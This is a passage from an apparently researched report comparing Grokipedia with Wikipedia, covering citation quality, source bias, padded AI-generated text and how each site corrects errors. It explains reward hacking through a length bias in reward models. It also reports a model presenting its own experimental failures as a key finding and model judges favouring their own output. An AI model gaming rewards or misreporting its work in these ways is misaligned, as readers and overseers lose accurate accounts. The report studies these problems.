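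*Epistemic Substitution*, a study from the University of California, Davis, repeated the comparison on a much later version of the site, using 1,000 pairs of articles collected in September 2026, again from the subjects with the most edits on Wikipedia. Grokipedia averaged 258 citations per article and Wikipedia 337. The finding that Grokipedia has twice as many citations therefore applies to the launch site as a whole, but not to these prominent subjects, on which Wikipedia's articles are already long and heavily sourced.

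The Davis team also found that Grokipedia spreads its citations unusually evenly. Its articles have about 21 per 1,000 words regardless of length, while Wikipedia's rate varies about three times as much between articles. The researchers say this is consistent with a mechanical quota, although they can't tell whether xAI set one. A careful writer would put more citations in a passage about a disputed massacre than in one about a footballer's early career. When the rate is fixed, readers can't use the number of citations to judge how well the evidence supports a passage.

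### Ratings from outside Wikipedia

Judging Grokipedia by a list that Wikipedia's editors wrote favours Wikipedia, because the same community chooses Wikipedia's sources. A rival would look worse if it cited equally good sources that those editors disliked. DiResta's *Source Wars and Bespoke Realities* reports that Larry Sanger, a co-founder of Wikipedia who now criticises it, argues that partisan bias explains why editors accept CNN and *The Washington Post* but avoid right-wing outlets such as *The Federalist*. One of the two Cornell researchers works part-time as a contractor for Wikimedia Enterprise, a business connected with Wikipedia, though they state that they did the study independently of it.

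The researchers therefore repeated their analysis with scores that do not depend on Wikipedia. These scores combine several sets of expert ratings of news sites and run from 0 to 1. Sites scoring 0.6 or more received 27.4% of Wikipedia's citations and 21.3% of Grokipedia's. Sites scoring 0.2 or less received only 0.03% of Grokipedia's citations (12,522 in all), but this was three times their share on Wikipedia.

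The first gap is weaker evidence than it appears, because the scores mainly cover news sites and leave most citations in both encyclopedias unrated. An encyclopedia that cited fewer newspapers and more government reports would have a smaller share of highly rated sources even if every report were excellent. The gap at the bottom of the scale is harder to dismiss, because it consists of citations to sites with very low ratings.

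Grokipedia cited the white nationalist forum Stormfront 42 times and the conspiracy site InfoWars 34 times, while English Wikipedia cited neither. Someone who rejects the experts' judgement of *The Federalist* could still accept their judgement of Stormfront. These are a tiny fraction of more than 40 million citations, so few readers will encounter one by chance. They are more common on subjects that Wikipedia's editors list as controversial, where readers most need good sources. On those subjects, 6.4% of Grokipedia's articles cited at least one site from the bottom of the expert scale, compared with 1.9% of Wikipedia's.

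A rating also leaves out how an article uses the source. Grokipedia's entry on the "Clinton body count", a conspiracy theory that Bill and Hillary Clinton had associates killed, cited InfoWars twice for lists of deaths that the site had compiled. That is a legitimate use, since InfoWars is the best evidence of what it published. But the entry described the lists as drawing on "public records and witness accounts" and did not mention the site's reputation for spreading falsehoods. A newspaper investigation of InfoWars would have been a better source for the passage, because it could have helped readers judge how far to believe the lists.

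### The political leaning of news sources

Mohammadi and Yasseri also compared the politics of the news outlets that Grokipedia and Wikipedia cite. They gave each outlet a score based on its social media audience, averaged the scores for each article, and subtracted Wikipedia's average from Grokipedia's. A positive result meant that Grokipedia's sources were, on average, further to the right than Wikipedia's.

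Where Grokipedia's articles closely resembled Wikipedia's, their news sources showed almost no difference in political leaning. In the rewritten articles, the sources shifted to the right on average, but many individual articles shifted to the left, and the news sources cited most often in this group still leaned left overall. Trinity College Dublin's May announcement, *Grokipedia selectively drawing on more right-leaning news sources, new study* (2026), described "a consistent shift" to the right in religion, history, and literature and art. "Consistent" overstates the published results, which show an average shift with considerable variation between articles.

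Which subjects shift most is also less certain than the overall pattern. An earlier version of the same research, *How Similar Are Grokipedia and Wikipedia?* (Yasseri and Mohammadi, 2025), found the strongest shifts in religion, history, languages and business. Religion and history appear in both versions' lists, so the evidence for them is firmer than for literature and art.

The scores are based on each outlet's audience, and a newspaper with conservative readers may be as accurate as one with liberal readers, so the shift to the right is not evidence that the sources became less reliable. Where Grokipedia kept Wikipedia's text, it also kept Wikipedia's choice of news outlets. This is evidence against Elon Musk's claim that Grokipedia corrects a bias in Wikipedia, because a correction should have changed the copied articles too.

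*Grokipedia vs Wikipedia* (Vlahos, Bied and De Bie, 2026) examined the wording of articles in a newer version of Grokipedia, 0.2, rather than their sources. The study had four language models rate the neutrality of articles on 1,394 members of government. The models rated 39% of Grokipedia's articles as biased, compared with 29.7% of Wikipedia's. All four rated Grokipedia as more biased, though the difference was smallest in the ratings by Grok, the model that wrote it. Grokipedia's articles on these people averaged about 6,500 words in version 0.2, down from about 15,500 in version 0.1, and the researchers warn that some findings about the launch version may no longer hold.

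The ranking is more informative than the percentages, because the share of articles rated biased depends largely on which models do the judging. Claude rated only 25% of all the articles neutral, while DeepSeek rated 86.9% neutral. The researchers based their definition of neutrality on Wikipedia's policy. When they removed it from the instructions in a test on 100 pairs of articles, the models gave the same rating 86% of the time, which suggests that the definition had little influence on the result.

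### Academic and government sources

In the Cornell comparison, Grokipedia appeared to rely more on research than Wikipedia does. Nineteen of its 100 most-cited websites were academic, compared with two of Wikipedia's. The Davis team collected 1,000 pairs in September 2026 and reached the opposite conclusion.

| Type of source | Wikipedia | Grokipedia |
|---|---|---|
| News | 43.5% | 30.9% |
| Academic | 26.7% | 9.9% |
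| Government | 8.2% | 12.4% |
| Companies | 7.1% | 12.2% |
| Reference works | 7.0% | 13.4% |
| Charities, campaign groups and think tanks | 4.3% | 11.8% |
| Opinion | 2.0% | 2.7% |
| Posts by private individuals | 1.4% | 6.6% |

Much of the disagreement probably comes from how the two teams counted. A list of the 100 most-cited websites shows how many academic sites are popular, but not what share of all citations go to academic work. It also misses books. About 10% of the Wikipedia citations in the Davis sample link to a book on Google Books or the Internet Archive, and a count of websites records these as links to an online library. Other citations to books have no link. The Davis team classified the book itself, so a scholarly biography of Stalin counted as academic wherever the link led.

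The different dates are unlikely to explain this. The Davis team also had copies of 69 Grokipedia articles from November 2025, shortly after the launch. Academic sources made up 9.9% of the citations in those copies and 10.4% in the same articles ten months later, and the articles' typical length hardly changed. This seems to conflict with the sharp fall that Vlahos and colleagues measured, but they studied only politicians, and the November copies may date from after the update to version 0.2.

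A language model, Gemini Flash 3.6, sorted the nearly 600,000 citations in the Davis study by type, and its mistakes could affect the table. Two people checked 200 citations and agreed on 150. Gemini matched their verdict on 134 of the 135 where a second model had agreed with it, but on only three of the 15 where the second model had not. Most of the hard cases involved similar types, such as opinion pieces and think-tank reports. The small difference in opinion pieces could therefore be an error, but the gap in academic sources is too large to be explained by such errors. That gap also appeared in all four broad subject areas. In science and technology, academic sources made up 25% of the citations in an average Grokipedia article and 35% in an average Wikipedia article.

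In both studies, government sources make up a larger share of Grokipedia's citations than of Wikipedia's, but this does not show that Grokipedia uses them well. For example, its article on the 2016 American presidential election cites a census table on who voted. The table is excellent evidence for a turnout figure. But if an article cited it to explain why turnout rose in one group, the explanation would be the model's own, even though the source is official. Wikipedia's editors try to avoid this with a rule against original research, which leads them to prefer journalists and historians who have already interpreted the documents.

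Academic sources carry a similar risk, because a citation to a journal article doesn't prove that the model read past the abstract or even opened the article. Singha Roy and colleagues found that research systems may cite many documents they never opened. Nobody outside xAI can check whether Grokipedia does the same.

### Citations that fail

Some citations lead to a real source that does not support the sentence. Grokipedia's article on the singer Feist said that her father died in May 2021, but the footnote led to a 2017 *Vice* ranking of the 60 best Canadian indie rock songs, published when he was still alive. Tuquero notes that Grokipedia added this line to an article otherwise copied from Wikipedia. Grokipedia made a milder error in its article on a military theorist's idea of the "culminating point", where it cited the right book but the wrong chapter, so a patient reader could still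 find the passage.

PolitiFact chose its examples to illustrate problems, so they can't be used to estimate an error rate. Its original report also said Grokipedia was wrong about the order in which the Nobel Prizes are presented, but Grokipedia was right, and PolitiFact published a correction.

The other kind of failed citation leads to a source that does not exist. A model that has learned what references look like can combine a plausible title with a real journal and a likely year. PolitiFact found invented sources in a US government report, *Make America Healthy Again*, in May 2025, but none of the examples it published from Grokipedia was an invented source. Mohammadi and Yasseri cite comparisons of language models which suggest that Grok invents references less often than many others, although inaccurate citations remain common. Those comparisons did not cover Grokipedia, so they are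 only indirect evidence about it.

Counting citations doesn't show whether a cited page supports the claim or even exists. *Vice* has the same rating whether or not its article mentions Feist's father. If a model made up an address on *The New York Times* website, a program that rates websites would record one more citation to a respected newspaper. A check for dead links would catch some invented addresses, but it would also flag genuine articles that have since moved.

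The best measurements of how often citations support the text come from systems other than Grokipedia. In WikiCrow's gene articles, 14% of the statements with a citation were not supported by it. The research systems that Singha Roy and colleagues tested overstated at least 22% of their main conclusions. The two rates are not directly comparable, because main conclusions are harder to support than single facts about a gene, but both are far higher than the share of Grokipedia's citations that go to blacklisted sites. A reader who checks only whether a footnote leads to a respectable source will therefore miss most of the faulty citations.

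A citation can also pass both tests without providing independent evidence. In the Cornell data, Grokipedia linked 1,050 times to conversations that users of X, Musk's social network, had with Grok and then shared. Its article on Guy Verhofstadt, a former Belgian prime minister, cited one of these for a sentence about a food contamination scandal. The user had asked Grok to "dig up some dirt" on him, and Grok ended its answer by describing its findings as "some solid, some speculative". The conversation exists and supports the sentence, but Grok wrote both the answer and the article. By September 2026, the Davis team had also found 269 citations to Grokipedia's own pages, in 29 of the 1,000 articles it collected. A reader who follows one of those footnotes reaches another generated article, whose sources also need checking.

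## Why generated pages are padded and what the extra text contains

Wikipedia's article about Bill Adair, the founder of PolitiFact, has 700 words, while Grokipedia's has 5,600. When Adair read both in November 2026, he compared Grok to a college student trying to reach a word count. He found that the Grokipedia article explained PolitiFact's rating scale eight times and mentioned his academic title four times. He also counted 32 errors in it. Seven looked invented, including an award from Manhattan College and a claim that PolitiFact began by checking a mayoral race in Tampa. At the same rate, a 700-word article would have contained four errors, but Wikipedia's contained none, so length explains only part of the difference.

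The site's other article about him mixes his life with that of Marion Danne "Bill" Adair, a baseball coach who died in 2002. In this version, he spends 19 years in minor league baseball, briefly manages the Chicago White Sox and then wins a Pulitzer Prize for journalism. Caulfield, who writes about fact-checking, argues that models combine two different things in this way much more often than they invent something. Padding may make such mix-ups more likely, because a system that searches widely for enough material to fill a long page will find more people with the same name.

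Adair thinks some of the extra text is useful. He thinks AI is good at finding tidbits in obscure corners of the internet that can give an article context and balance, and that Wikipedia's overworked editors could use this help. But a search that turns up useful facts also turns up trivial ones, and a person or a program has to decide which to leave out.

### How long generated text is

Other journalists have had similar experiences with their own entries. *Grokipedia’s Politicized Hallucinations (About Me)* (Savage, 2026) reports that the author's entry contained correct basic facts about his career, along with many minor details and some politically slanted inventions. A writer for Prospect magazine found that their entry was extremely flattering and almost five times as long as the one on Wikipedia. Journalists who write about their entries probably have more to complain about than most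 people, so these cases don't show how long a typical article is.

Saeed and Razniewski provide a better measure by comparing Grokipedia with LLMpedia on 1,000 heavily edited Wikipedia subjects. Grokipedia's articles averaged 7,376 words and LLMpedia's 2,016. The subjects were the same, so the difference must come from the systems. Developers can also change article length. Grokipedia's articles on politicians, for example, were much shorter in version 0.2.

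Some models write too much even when they have a target length. Lyu and Ke (2025), in *Not too long do read*, collected about 35,600 very short summaries that researchers had written of other people's papers, mostly in biology and medicine. They gave five downloadable models each paper's abstract, the length of its human summary and a few examples. The table also shows how many names of people, places, organisations and similar things each writer included per 100 words, a rough measure of how specific the text is.

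| Writer | Average length in words | Names per 100 words |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers | 25 | 5.6 |
| Gemma 3 | 29 | 4.5 |
| Llama 4 | 43 | 3.5 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 60 | 4.1 |
| gpt-oss | 62 | 6.3 |
| Qwen3 | 153 | 4.9 |

All the models except Gemma 3 greatly exceeded the target length. A few enormous, repetitive summaries raised the averages for Qwen3 and Llama 4 above their usual length. The gpt-oss summaries were consistently long, but they were also more specific than the researchers' own, so at least some of the extra words carried information. They were also the hardest to read. A standard formula based on word and sentence length rated the researchers' summaries as suitable for a reader with about 15 years of schooling, and those by gpt-oss for one with almost 24.

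Newer models may keep to a word limit more reliably, but a page can be the right length and still be mostly padding.

### Four kinds of padding

Repetition is the easiest kind to recognise, as in the eight explanations of a rating scale. It often occurs when a model drafts each section separately and explains the same thing again in each one. STORM's developers added a final step to remove repetition, presumably because they had run into this. Repetition can also multiply errors, as in the investment memo on Home Depot that made the same false statement in three sections.

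Trivial detail is harder to identify because it can be accurate and well sourced. An article about a bridge might list the dishes served at the lunch after its opening. If a local newspaper printed the menu, an auditor would mark the claim as supported, even though hardly anyone who looks up the bridge will want to know what was served.

Empty statements of importance claim that something mattered without adding a fact. For example, Grokipedia's merged article on Adair says that his short time in charge of the White Sox "highlighted" his "readiness for higher-level responsibilities". Nobody could confirm or refute this. Audits of atomic claims usually skip such sentences because they are opinion, so a page full of them could still get an excellent score.

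The remaining kind of extra text is figures and grades with little or no basis. Longterm Wiki's entry for the website of Epoch AI, a research group that tracks progress in AI, gives the site an importance of 72 out of 100 and a credibility of 4 out of 5. According to a note, the credibility rating is based on the publisher, Epoch AI. If the wiki applies this rule throughout, a careful dataset and a hasty blog post from the same group will receive the same grade. Readers can't tell why the importance score is 72 rather than 71. It may be only a model's impression, although the two digits make it look like a measurement.

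### Why models write too much

Much of the padding comes from how developers turn a text-predicting program into a helpful chatbot. People compare pairs of answers and choose the better one. Developers train a second program, called a reward model, to predict these choices, then train the chatbot to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. This method is known as reinforcement learning from human feedback.

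People often have good reason to choose a longer answer, such as when it includes a step that the shorter one leaves out. But the reward model may learn the simpler rule that longer answers are better, and the chatbot can then raise its score by adding words. Researchers call this reward hacking, which means getting a higher score without doing better at the task the score is meant to measure. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey of the subject, describes exploiting writing style, especially length, as the most common form.

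The bias starts in the examples used to train reward models. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) examined the data behind widely used reward models and found that features such as wordiness were unevenly spread between the answers people had chosen and those they had rejected. It also tested reward models and chatbots acting as judges, which preferred the wordier answer 60.1% of the time and the more structured one, such as a list, 89.5% of the time. Since 50% would mean no preference, the bias towards length was modest and the bias towards structure very strong.

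Training can turn a small preference for longer answers into a large increase in length. *Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs* (2026) reports that a standard training method doubled the average answer of Qwen3-8B, a small Chinese model, from 1,171 to 2,343 tokens on a set of difficult questions. With a method that adjusts rewards for length, the model's score rose from 77.2 to 92.8 while its answers stayed almost the same length as before training, at 1,178 tokens. This improvement was at least comparable to that from the standard method, so most of the text the standard method added did not improve quality.

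Developers have known about this bias for years, and some newer reward models seem to have overcorrected. *One Bias After Another* (2026) tested five reward models on choosing between right and wrong answers to school mathematics problems. DeBERTa, an older model, picked the right answer 84% of the time when it was the long one, but only about half the time when it was the concise one. When the researchers cancelled out the effect of length, it did no better than chance in either case, so it had apparently been relying on length alone. The four newer models did better when the right answer was concise (75% to 85%) than when it was long (56% to 71%). This is encouraging, but a preference for short solutions to mathematics problems may not carry over to encyclopedia articles, which have no single right answer to stop at.

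Model judges can bring back the bias toward length after training. A wiki may use a model to choose between drafts or grade finished pages, so the pages have to suit that model's preferences. *The shelf life of LLM findings* (Queen and Zou, 2026) retested 50 well-known findings about language models on 20 models released up to September 2026. Model judges' preference for longer answers had weakened but not disappeared, and their preference for their own output had become stronger. This is a particular problem when the same model writes and grades a wiki's pages, because it is unlikely to mark down its own habits.

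Fixed page templates also add text. LLMpedia gives every article six or seven sections, however little anyone knows about the subject. Suppose the only recorded facts about a village school are its location, its opening year and the name of one head teacher, which would fit into two sentences. If the template has headings such as "History", "Curriculum" and "Legacy", the model has to leave sections almost empty, repeat the three facts or write something it cannot support. The evidence that templates cause padding is indirect. They would help explain why so many claims about LLMpedia's obscure subjects are unverifiable, but a lack of online sources could also be the reason.

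Quality scores have a similar effect if they count things such as tables and links. A table can save the reader time, and a program can count tables far more easily than it can judge whether they are useful. But if more tables raise the score, a model that revises pages to improve their scores will turn a clear sentence into a two-row table. Nobody seems to have measured how much padding this adds to wikis. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* reports a strong preference for structured answers, which suggests that replacing the count with a model's rating would not remove the incentive.

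### How padding makes a page less reliable

A longer page contains more claims. The investment memos contained roughly 50 claims per 1,000 words. If encyclopedia articles are similar, an average Grokipedia article in the 1,000-subject comparison has about 370 claims and an LLMpedia article about 100. At the refuted rates Saeed and Razniewski found (1.8% and 0.8%), about seven claims in a Grokipedia article and one in an LLMpedia article would contradict Wikipedia. The difference in length accounts for more of this gap than the difference in error rates. The Grokipedia estimate may be too high, since padded prose probably contains fewer separate claims per word.

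Padding can also make a page look more accurate than it is. An article with 20 claims, two of them false, has a true rate of 90%. If the author model repeats one of the true claims seven more times and the auditors count every repeat, 25 of 27 claims are correct and the true rate rises to 93%. The article still contains both false claims, and a reader has to get through more text to find them.

Even when every sentence is true, the most important one may be hard to find. An article on a treatment might report in its thirtieth paragraph that the largest trial found no benefit. Readers who stop after the introduction will get the wrong idea, and those who finish the article may too if it gives a trial of 40 people as much space as one of 4,000. Readers of a traditional encyclopedia can judge a study's importance by how much space the author gives it, but templates and repetition make that impossible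 in generated articles.

To avoid this, a model has to recognise which findings matter, and recent evidence suggests that even the best models find this difficult. Epoch AI has tested models on its own staff's work, using the standards it applies to people. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, October 2026) reports that the leading models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the requirements on average. In one task, GPT-6 Astra ran a small experiment on other models but set their output limit too low, so 22% of the runs could not return an answer. It then presented these failures as a key finding about the models' abilities. In another task, Fable 5.1 had many examples of Epoch's style but designed a chart too crowded to communicate its point, while a human designer produced a simple one.

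Hong (2026) describes the next round, which covered six newer models, in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* None of the six reached the standard for an employee on any task. In research work they still had trouble picking out the key findings, and they preferred their own output to better work by people.

Epoch's tasks involve original research and design, and they reflect one organisation's standards, so the scores don't show how good an encyclopedia article by these models would be. Summarising a settled subject may be easier, because earlier authors have already decided what matters. Still, the crowded chart and the misread experiment are closely related to padding, because in both cases the model had the necessary information but failed to judge what deserved the reader's attention. Hong and colleagues noticed more broadly that models did well on clearly defined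 tasks such as coding and worse on those that called for judgement. Deciding that an article is better without a fact takes more judgement than finding the fact.

### When length is useful

A long article may cover more. Wikipedia's article on Adair has no criticism of his work, and a version twice as long that included some would serve readers better. Also, not everyone reads an article from beginning to end. Someone who wants a single date can search the page, and is more likely to find it in a 5,000-word article than in a 500-word one.

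Some generated articles do provide this kind of coverage. *Analyzing the Mistakes in Grokipedia's Entry for Alliterative Verse* (2025) is a specialist's review of Grokipedia's account of modern poets who revived an old form of verse built on repeated opening sounds. The specialist checked every quotation from Tolkien, Lewis and Auden and found them all accurate, and the entry contained no outright inventions. A reader without access to Wikipedia might well have found it helpful. But it also contained subtle mistakes, which led the specialist to call it "dangerously almost accurate". A newcomer would benefit from the entry's breadth but would be unlikely to notice the mistakes.

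Whether writing at greater length makes a model less truthful is also an open question, according to *Is Length Really A Liability?* (2026). A model that has to write more may run out of reliable information and start to guess, or it may add conditions and exceptions that a short answer would omit. Singha Roy and colleagues tested remedies for overstated conclusions, which made reports longer as well as more faithful. Hedges take up space, and a wiki that cut its pages to a fixed length might lose them before it lost the padding.

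One way to tell coverage from padding is to delete a sentence and check what the reader can no longer find out. An editor could cut seven of the eight explanations of PolitiFact's rating scale without losing any information. The same is true of the sentence about readiness for higher-level responsibilities, which would fit almost anyone who had been promoted. But cutting a sourced criticism of PolitiFact would remove something readers couldn't get from the rest of the page. A grade can also be cut if nothing on the page shows what evidence would have changed it.

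A wiki builder could automate part of this test by counting the distinct supported claims per 1,000 words. The count would fall when a page repeated itself or filled a section with general praise. It would not catch trivial details, because every supported claim would count equally and what is trivial depends on the subject. Grokipedia's merged article gives Adair's height as 6 feet, although Adair the journalist is 5 feet 8. Readers expect to find height in an article about a baseball player, but few would look for it in one about a journalist.

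## How errors are checked and corrected on live sites

The main error on Grokipedia's merged page is that it describes two men, so correcting Adair's height would not help much. Whether a reader can get either error fixed depends on who reviews the request and what they check it against.

### How a correction moves through Grokipedia

When Grokipedia opened in October 2025, readers could not change anything. Version 0.2, released a few weeks later, let them propose edits. Hart's *Anyone can try to edit Grokipedia 0.2* (The Verge, 2025) describes the procedure. A reader highlights text, clicks "Suggest Edit" and summarizes the change in a form, with the option of adding new wording and sources. Only registered members can do this, according to the European Digital Media Observatory (EDMO). Grok then accepts or rejects the suggestion and makes any accepted change itself.

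Each suggestion starts as "in review", becomes "approved" or "rejected", and ends as "implemented" if the change reaches the article. In the first few months, half of all suggestions received a decision within about three minutes. Every article has a public log of its suggestions and their outcomes, although readers could not see past edits when Tuquero examined the site in November 2025.

Grokipedia's suggestion form works best for small corrections because each suggestion refers to a highlighted passage. If a page merged two people, the error wouldn't be confined to one passage, and a reader who wanted the page split would have to explain this in a form meant for changing a sentence or two.

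The outcome can also depend on how the reader words the request. Hart found that Grok made opposite decisions on two similar suggestions that were worded differently. Wikipedia's editors are inconsistent too, but another editor can see a bad decision and reverse it, while a Grokipedia reader can only try again with Grok. People who want to slant an article can also keep rewording a request until Grok accepts it.

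Readers of Wikipedia and Grokipedia have tried to fix different things. Hadad and colleagues compared editing in the first weeks of Grokipedia's suggestion system, using 845 pages that had received at least two edits on each site. Wikipedia's editors concentrated on people in the news, such as Dick Cheney, who had just died, and Zohran Mamdani, who had just won office. Grokipedia's contributors paid little attention to these pages and focused instead on Elon Musk and his companies, Hitler, Putin, and long-running controversies such as climate change. The pattern may have changed since, but it suggests that Grokipedia could rely less than Wikipedia on its readers to keep it up to date. Grok soon became another source of updates.

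### Grok's suggestions to itself

The Tow Center for Digital Journalism at Columbia University collected Grokipedia's public record of edits from October 2025 to January 2026. *Grok Is Now Editing Itself* (Columbia Journalism Review, 2026) reports the results. Edits suggested by Grok rose sharply in December, overtook those suggested by people and came to make up more than three-quarters of the total. Grok accepted about two-thirds of its own suggestions and 70% of those from people.

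Grok therefore rejected its own suggestions slightly more often than its readers' suggestions, so it does not appear to simply approve its own work. In one case it suggested adding to the page on Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez, a Democratic member of Congress, that she had refused an interview with a Fox News host. It then rejected the idea, as many human editors would have, because the addition would favour "minor interpersonal conflict over empirical substance".

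These rates don't show whether Grok's decisions were right, because nobody has checked a sample of the decisions against outside evidence. On 31 January 2026, Grok suggested adding to Musk's entry that he had never been mentioned in the files on the sex offender Jeffrey Epstein. A new batch of files, which the US government had released the day before, mentioned him several times. CJR does not report whether Grok accepted the suggestion, but to reject it, Grok would have had to detect an error in its own work.

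According to CJR, Grok's suggestions seem to come from trending topics and daily news on X. This may help keep prominent pages current, but it is a poor way to find old mistakes. Posts on X are unlikely to draw attention to a baseball coach who died in 2002, so the merged page on Adair could stay wrong even after thousands of edits to other pages.

Grokipedia labels its articles as fact-checked, yet Grok later accepted 70% of the changes that readers proposed. Some of these changes covered events that happened after the check. The rest must have been changes that Grok rated as improvements but had not made during its own check.

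### The freeze

In the summer of 2026, DiResta and Robertson noticed that some suggestions had been in review for more than six weeks. They first wondered whether Grok was avoiding sensitive subjects, so they submitted the plain, easily confirmed fact that SpaceX had gone public on 12 June. Other readers had already suggested this, some the day after the sale, and their requests were still in review.

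To find out how far the problem extended, the researchers needed a list of popular pages, which Grokipedia does not publish. They used its search box, which returns the most-viewed pages with a given word in their title. Searching for the 10,000 most common words in the site's titles gave them more than 300,000 pages. They analysed 34,519 pages with at least one suggested edit, which had received 225,496 suggestions in total.

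None of those suggestions had received a decision after about 24 April. On the page about ChatGPT, Grok approved 12 edits submitted that day and none submitted later. Entries on leading politicians of both parties and one on a second-division football club had stopped changing, which made the researchers' first explanation unlikely. By early August, 13,002 suggestions were waiting.

A flood of spam would be another possible explanation, but 97% of the submissions were factual updates, and before the freeze Grok had approved 76.5% of these. The order of events points to a cause inside xAI. Two automated accounts, "grok" and "Grok Editor", had submitted 57.8% of all the suggestions, and they stopped in stages between March and mid-April, before the decisions ended. (The Tow Center's higher figure of three-quarters describes the months when Grok was most active, while this one also covers the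 months when only people were submitting.)

People still sent in an average of 216 suggestions a week during the freeze. At that rate only about 3,000 would have arrived, so most of the 13,002 were probably already waiting when it began. Grokipedia may have been falling behind for some time before the freeze.

The site could still have been updating its articles without recording the changes. To test this, DiResta and Robertson compared copies of about 480 pages that the Internet Archive had saved both before and after 24 April. The text was identical in every pair. If even 1% of such pages had changed, the chance of finding no changes among 480 would have been less than one in a hundred.

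The freeze wasted a lot of unpaid work. Thirteen people had submitted nearly 40,000 edits, 42.6% of all suggestions from humans, and the most active had proposed over 8,000 corrections on 4,000 pages. One frequent contributor wrote that an xAI employee had acknowledged the problem but could not say when it would end. The freeze also left people unable to get inaccurate biographies of themselves changed. In Klonick, DiResta and Patja's podcast *Grokipedia’s Deafening Silence with Renée DiResta* (2026), DiResta described her entry as very good in some parts and badly wrong in others.

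The researchers found a second problem when they compared the site with the Tow Center's earlier copy of the edit record. Many suggestions that Grok had accepted now appeared as rejected. Grokipedia seems to have rewritten its articles in bulk on 14 March. Each suggestion refers to a highlighted passage, and when the software could no longer find that passage, it marked the suggestion as rejected, with the message "Highlighted section not found". On the page about the actress Prunella Scales, nine of the ten approved edits from the week of the launch now appeared as rejected, although the article seemed to include the changes.

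A wrong status in a log matters less to readers than a wrong fact in an article, but the logs are the main public evidence of how Grok makes decisions. An approval rate calculated from them now could be too low, and DiResta and Robertson's 76.5% may be an underestimate for this reason. The Tow Center's 70% is less likely to be affected because the centre collected its data before March. Without the centre's copy of the data, the change would have been very hard to detect.

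### After the restart

Grokipedia resumed processing edits in the last days of September 2026, after a pause of more than five months. Version 0.3 followed almost immediately, with a new logo and redesigns of the home page and live edit log, according to *马斯克的AI维基百科Grokipedia推出v0.3版本* (2026), a report by the Chinese technology news site IT之家.

Alexios Mantzarlis, who studies online deception, then looked at Grokipedia's pages on ten countries that had changed leaders since April. He published the results on 2 October in *Briefing* (Silverman and Mantzarlis, 2026), a newsletter from the publication Indicator. Eight of the ten pages had the wrong head of government. Benin's page named Patrice Talon as president, although Romuald Wadagni had replaced him in May. The pages on Colombia, Costa Rica, Iraq and Morocco did not mention the new leaders. Hungary's page included Péter Magyar's election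 victory over Viktor Orbán, but described Magyar's time as prime minister as still to come.

Some biographies were more up to date. In *Slopopedia lurches back*, a blog post from the same week, Camestros Felapton (2026) noted that Grokipedia now recorded the deaths of well-known people such as the actor Sam Neill, and that Andy Burnham had become prime minister of the United Kingdom. Yet the page on the United Kingdom that Mantzarlis read still named Keir Starmer as prime minister more than two months after Burnham took over, so readers could get different answers depending on which page they opened.

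The same thing happened within single pages. The third paragraph of the SpaceX article mentioned the company's share sale in June, while later sections described it as a future event. The article on the Indian Premier League, a cricket tournament, named the winner of the 2026 season in one place but said elsewhere that the season was due to begin on 28 March. Grok had apparently updated the prominent sentence in each article and left the others unchanged. A reader who sees both versions can tell that one is wrong, but a search engine or chatbot may pass on only the outdated one.

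Mantzarlis chose these countries because their leaders had changed, so eight out of ten does not indicate Grokipedia's overall error rate. He also checked within days of the restart, when Grok had a large backlog. But a month later, Adair still described the articles as often out of date. He credits the site with showing readers' requests and whether Grok approved them, though he finds it less open than Wikipedia, which records every change and gives details of the editors who made them.

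### How corrections work on Wikipedia

On Wikipedia, a correction usually takes effect before anyone reviews it. The site saves the old version, and other editors can restore it if they disagree with the change. An editor updated the United Kingdom page on the day Burnham took office. Wikipedia receives about a quarter of a million edits a day, according to The Next Web's *Elon Musk's AI answer to Wikipedia has quietly stopped updating*, more than DiResta and Robertson found in their whole sample of Grokipedia's history. Many Wikipedia edits are trivial and some are vandalism, so the number is a poor measure of accuracy, but it does show that corrections don't depend on a single reviewer. If one Wikipedia editor loses interest, others can continue, whereas Grokipedia's updates stopped across the whole site at once.

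Adair would also have to make a request and wait on Wikipedia, because its conflict-of-interest policy bars him from editing the article about himself. *Beyond opening up the black box* (2017), a study by a longtime Wikipedia editor, describes how such requests were handled in 2015. A professor who wanted a change would write a message on the article's discussion page and add a short tag. Within minutes, a program found the tag, summarised the request and put it in a central queue. On 19 May 2015, 87 requests were waiting there.

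The program only sorted the queue, and a volunteer, most likely one who specialised in such requests, would then read the message and decide. This takes longer than Grok's three minutes, and a shortage of volunteers could leave a request unanswered for a long time. But the requester could discuss the request with the volunteer, and anyone could read the exchange later. A volunteer could also deal with problems that do not fit into a box for replacement text, such as a page that covers two people as if they were one.

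These arrangements rely on people having enough time. Bjork-James (2026) points out in *The Wikimedia Foundation, Wikipedia, and Artificial Intelligence* that Wikipedia has few active editors for its number of articles. An editor can need an afternoon to check an article that a language model wrote in a minute. Much of Wikipedia's response to AI has aimed to stop this imbalance from overwhelming its volunteers.

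### Wikipedia's rules on text from language models

English Wikipedia adopted limits on AI text one at a time. Editors had deadlocked over an earlier general policy, partly because they could not agree on harmless uses such as checking grammar. They found it easier to agree on specific cases.

One of these concerns new pages that nobody appears to have reviewed. Wikipedia normally discusses a page before deleting it, but a rule known as G15 lets administrators delete such a page at once if it has any of three signs:

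- text addressed to the person using the chatbot, such as an offer to expand the article
- references that do not exist and that no plausible mistake would explain
- nonsensical citations

A person would have removed all three faults after even a quick look. The rule therefore tests whether anyone read the page, which is much easier to judge than whether a model wrote it. On 24 November 2025, editors went further and adopted a guideline against using language models to write new articles from scratch, which Willison (2025) quotes in full. Other rules let editors hide obviously model-generated comments in formal discussions. This keeps debates over corrections between people, whereas on Grokipedia, Grok often generates both sides.

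The November guideline covered only new articles. A long debate about a stronger one continued into January 2026. A ban on using language models to generate or rewrite article text followed in March, with exceptions for copy-editing and translation. Editors can still have a model improve the grammar of their own writing, as long as they review the result and the model adds no content.

An investigation by Wiki Education, a nonprofit that helps university students write Wikipedia articles as coursework, shows why a rule against fake references was not enough. The organisation reported in January 2026 that it had run 3,078 new articles from its courses through Pangram, a program that detects AI writing. Pangram flagged 178. Staff checked the flagged articles against their cited sources and found nonexistent references in only about 7%. More than two-thirds failed the check because they cited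 real, relevant sources that did not contain the information attributed to them.

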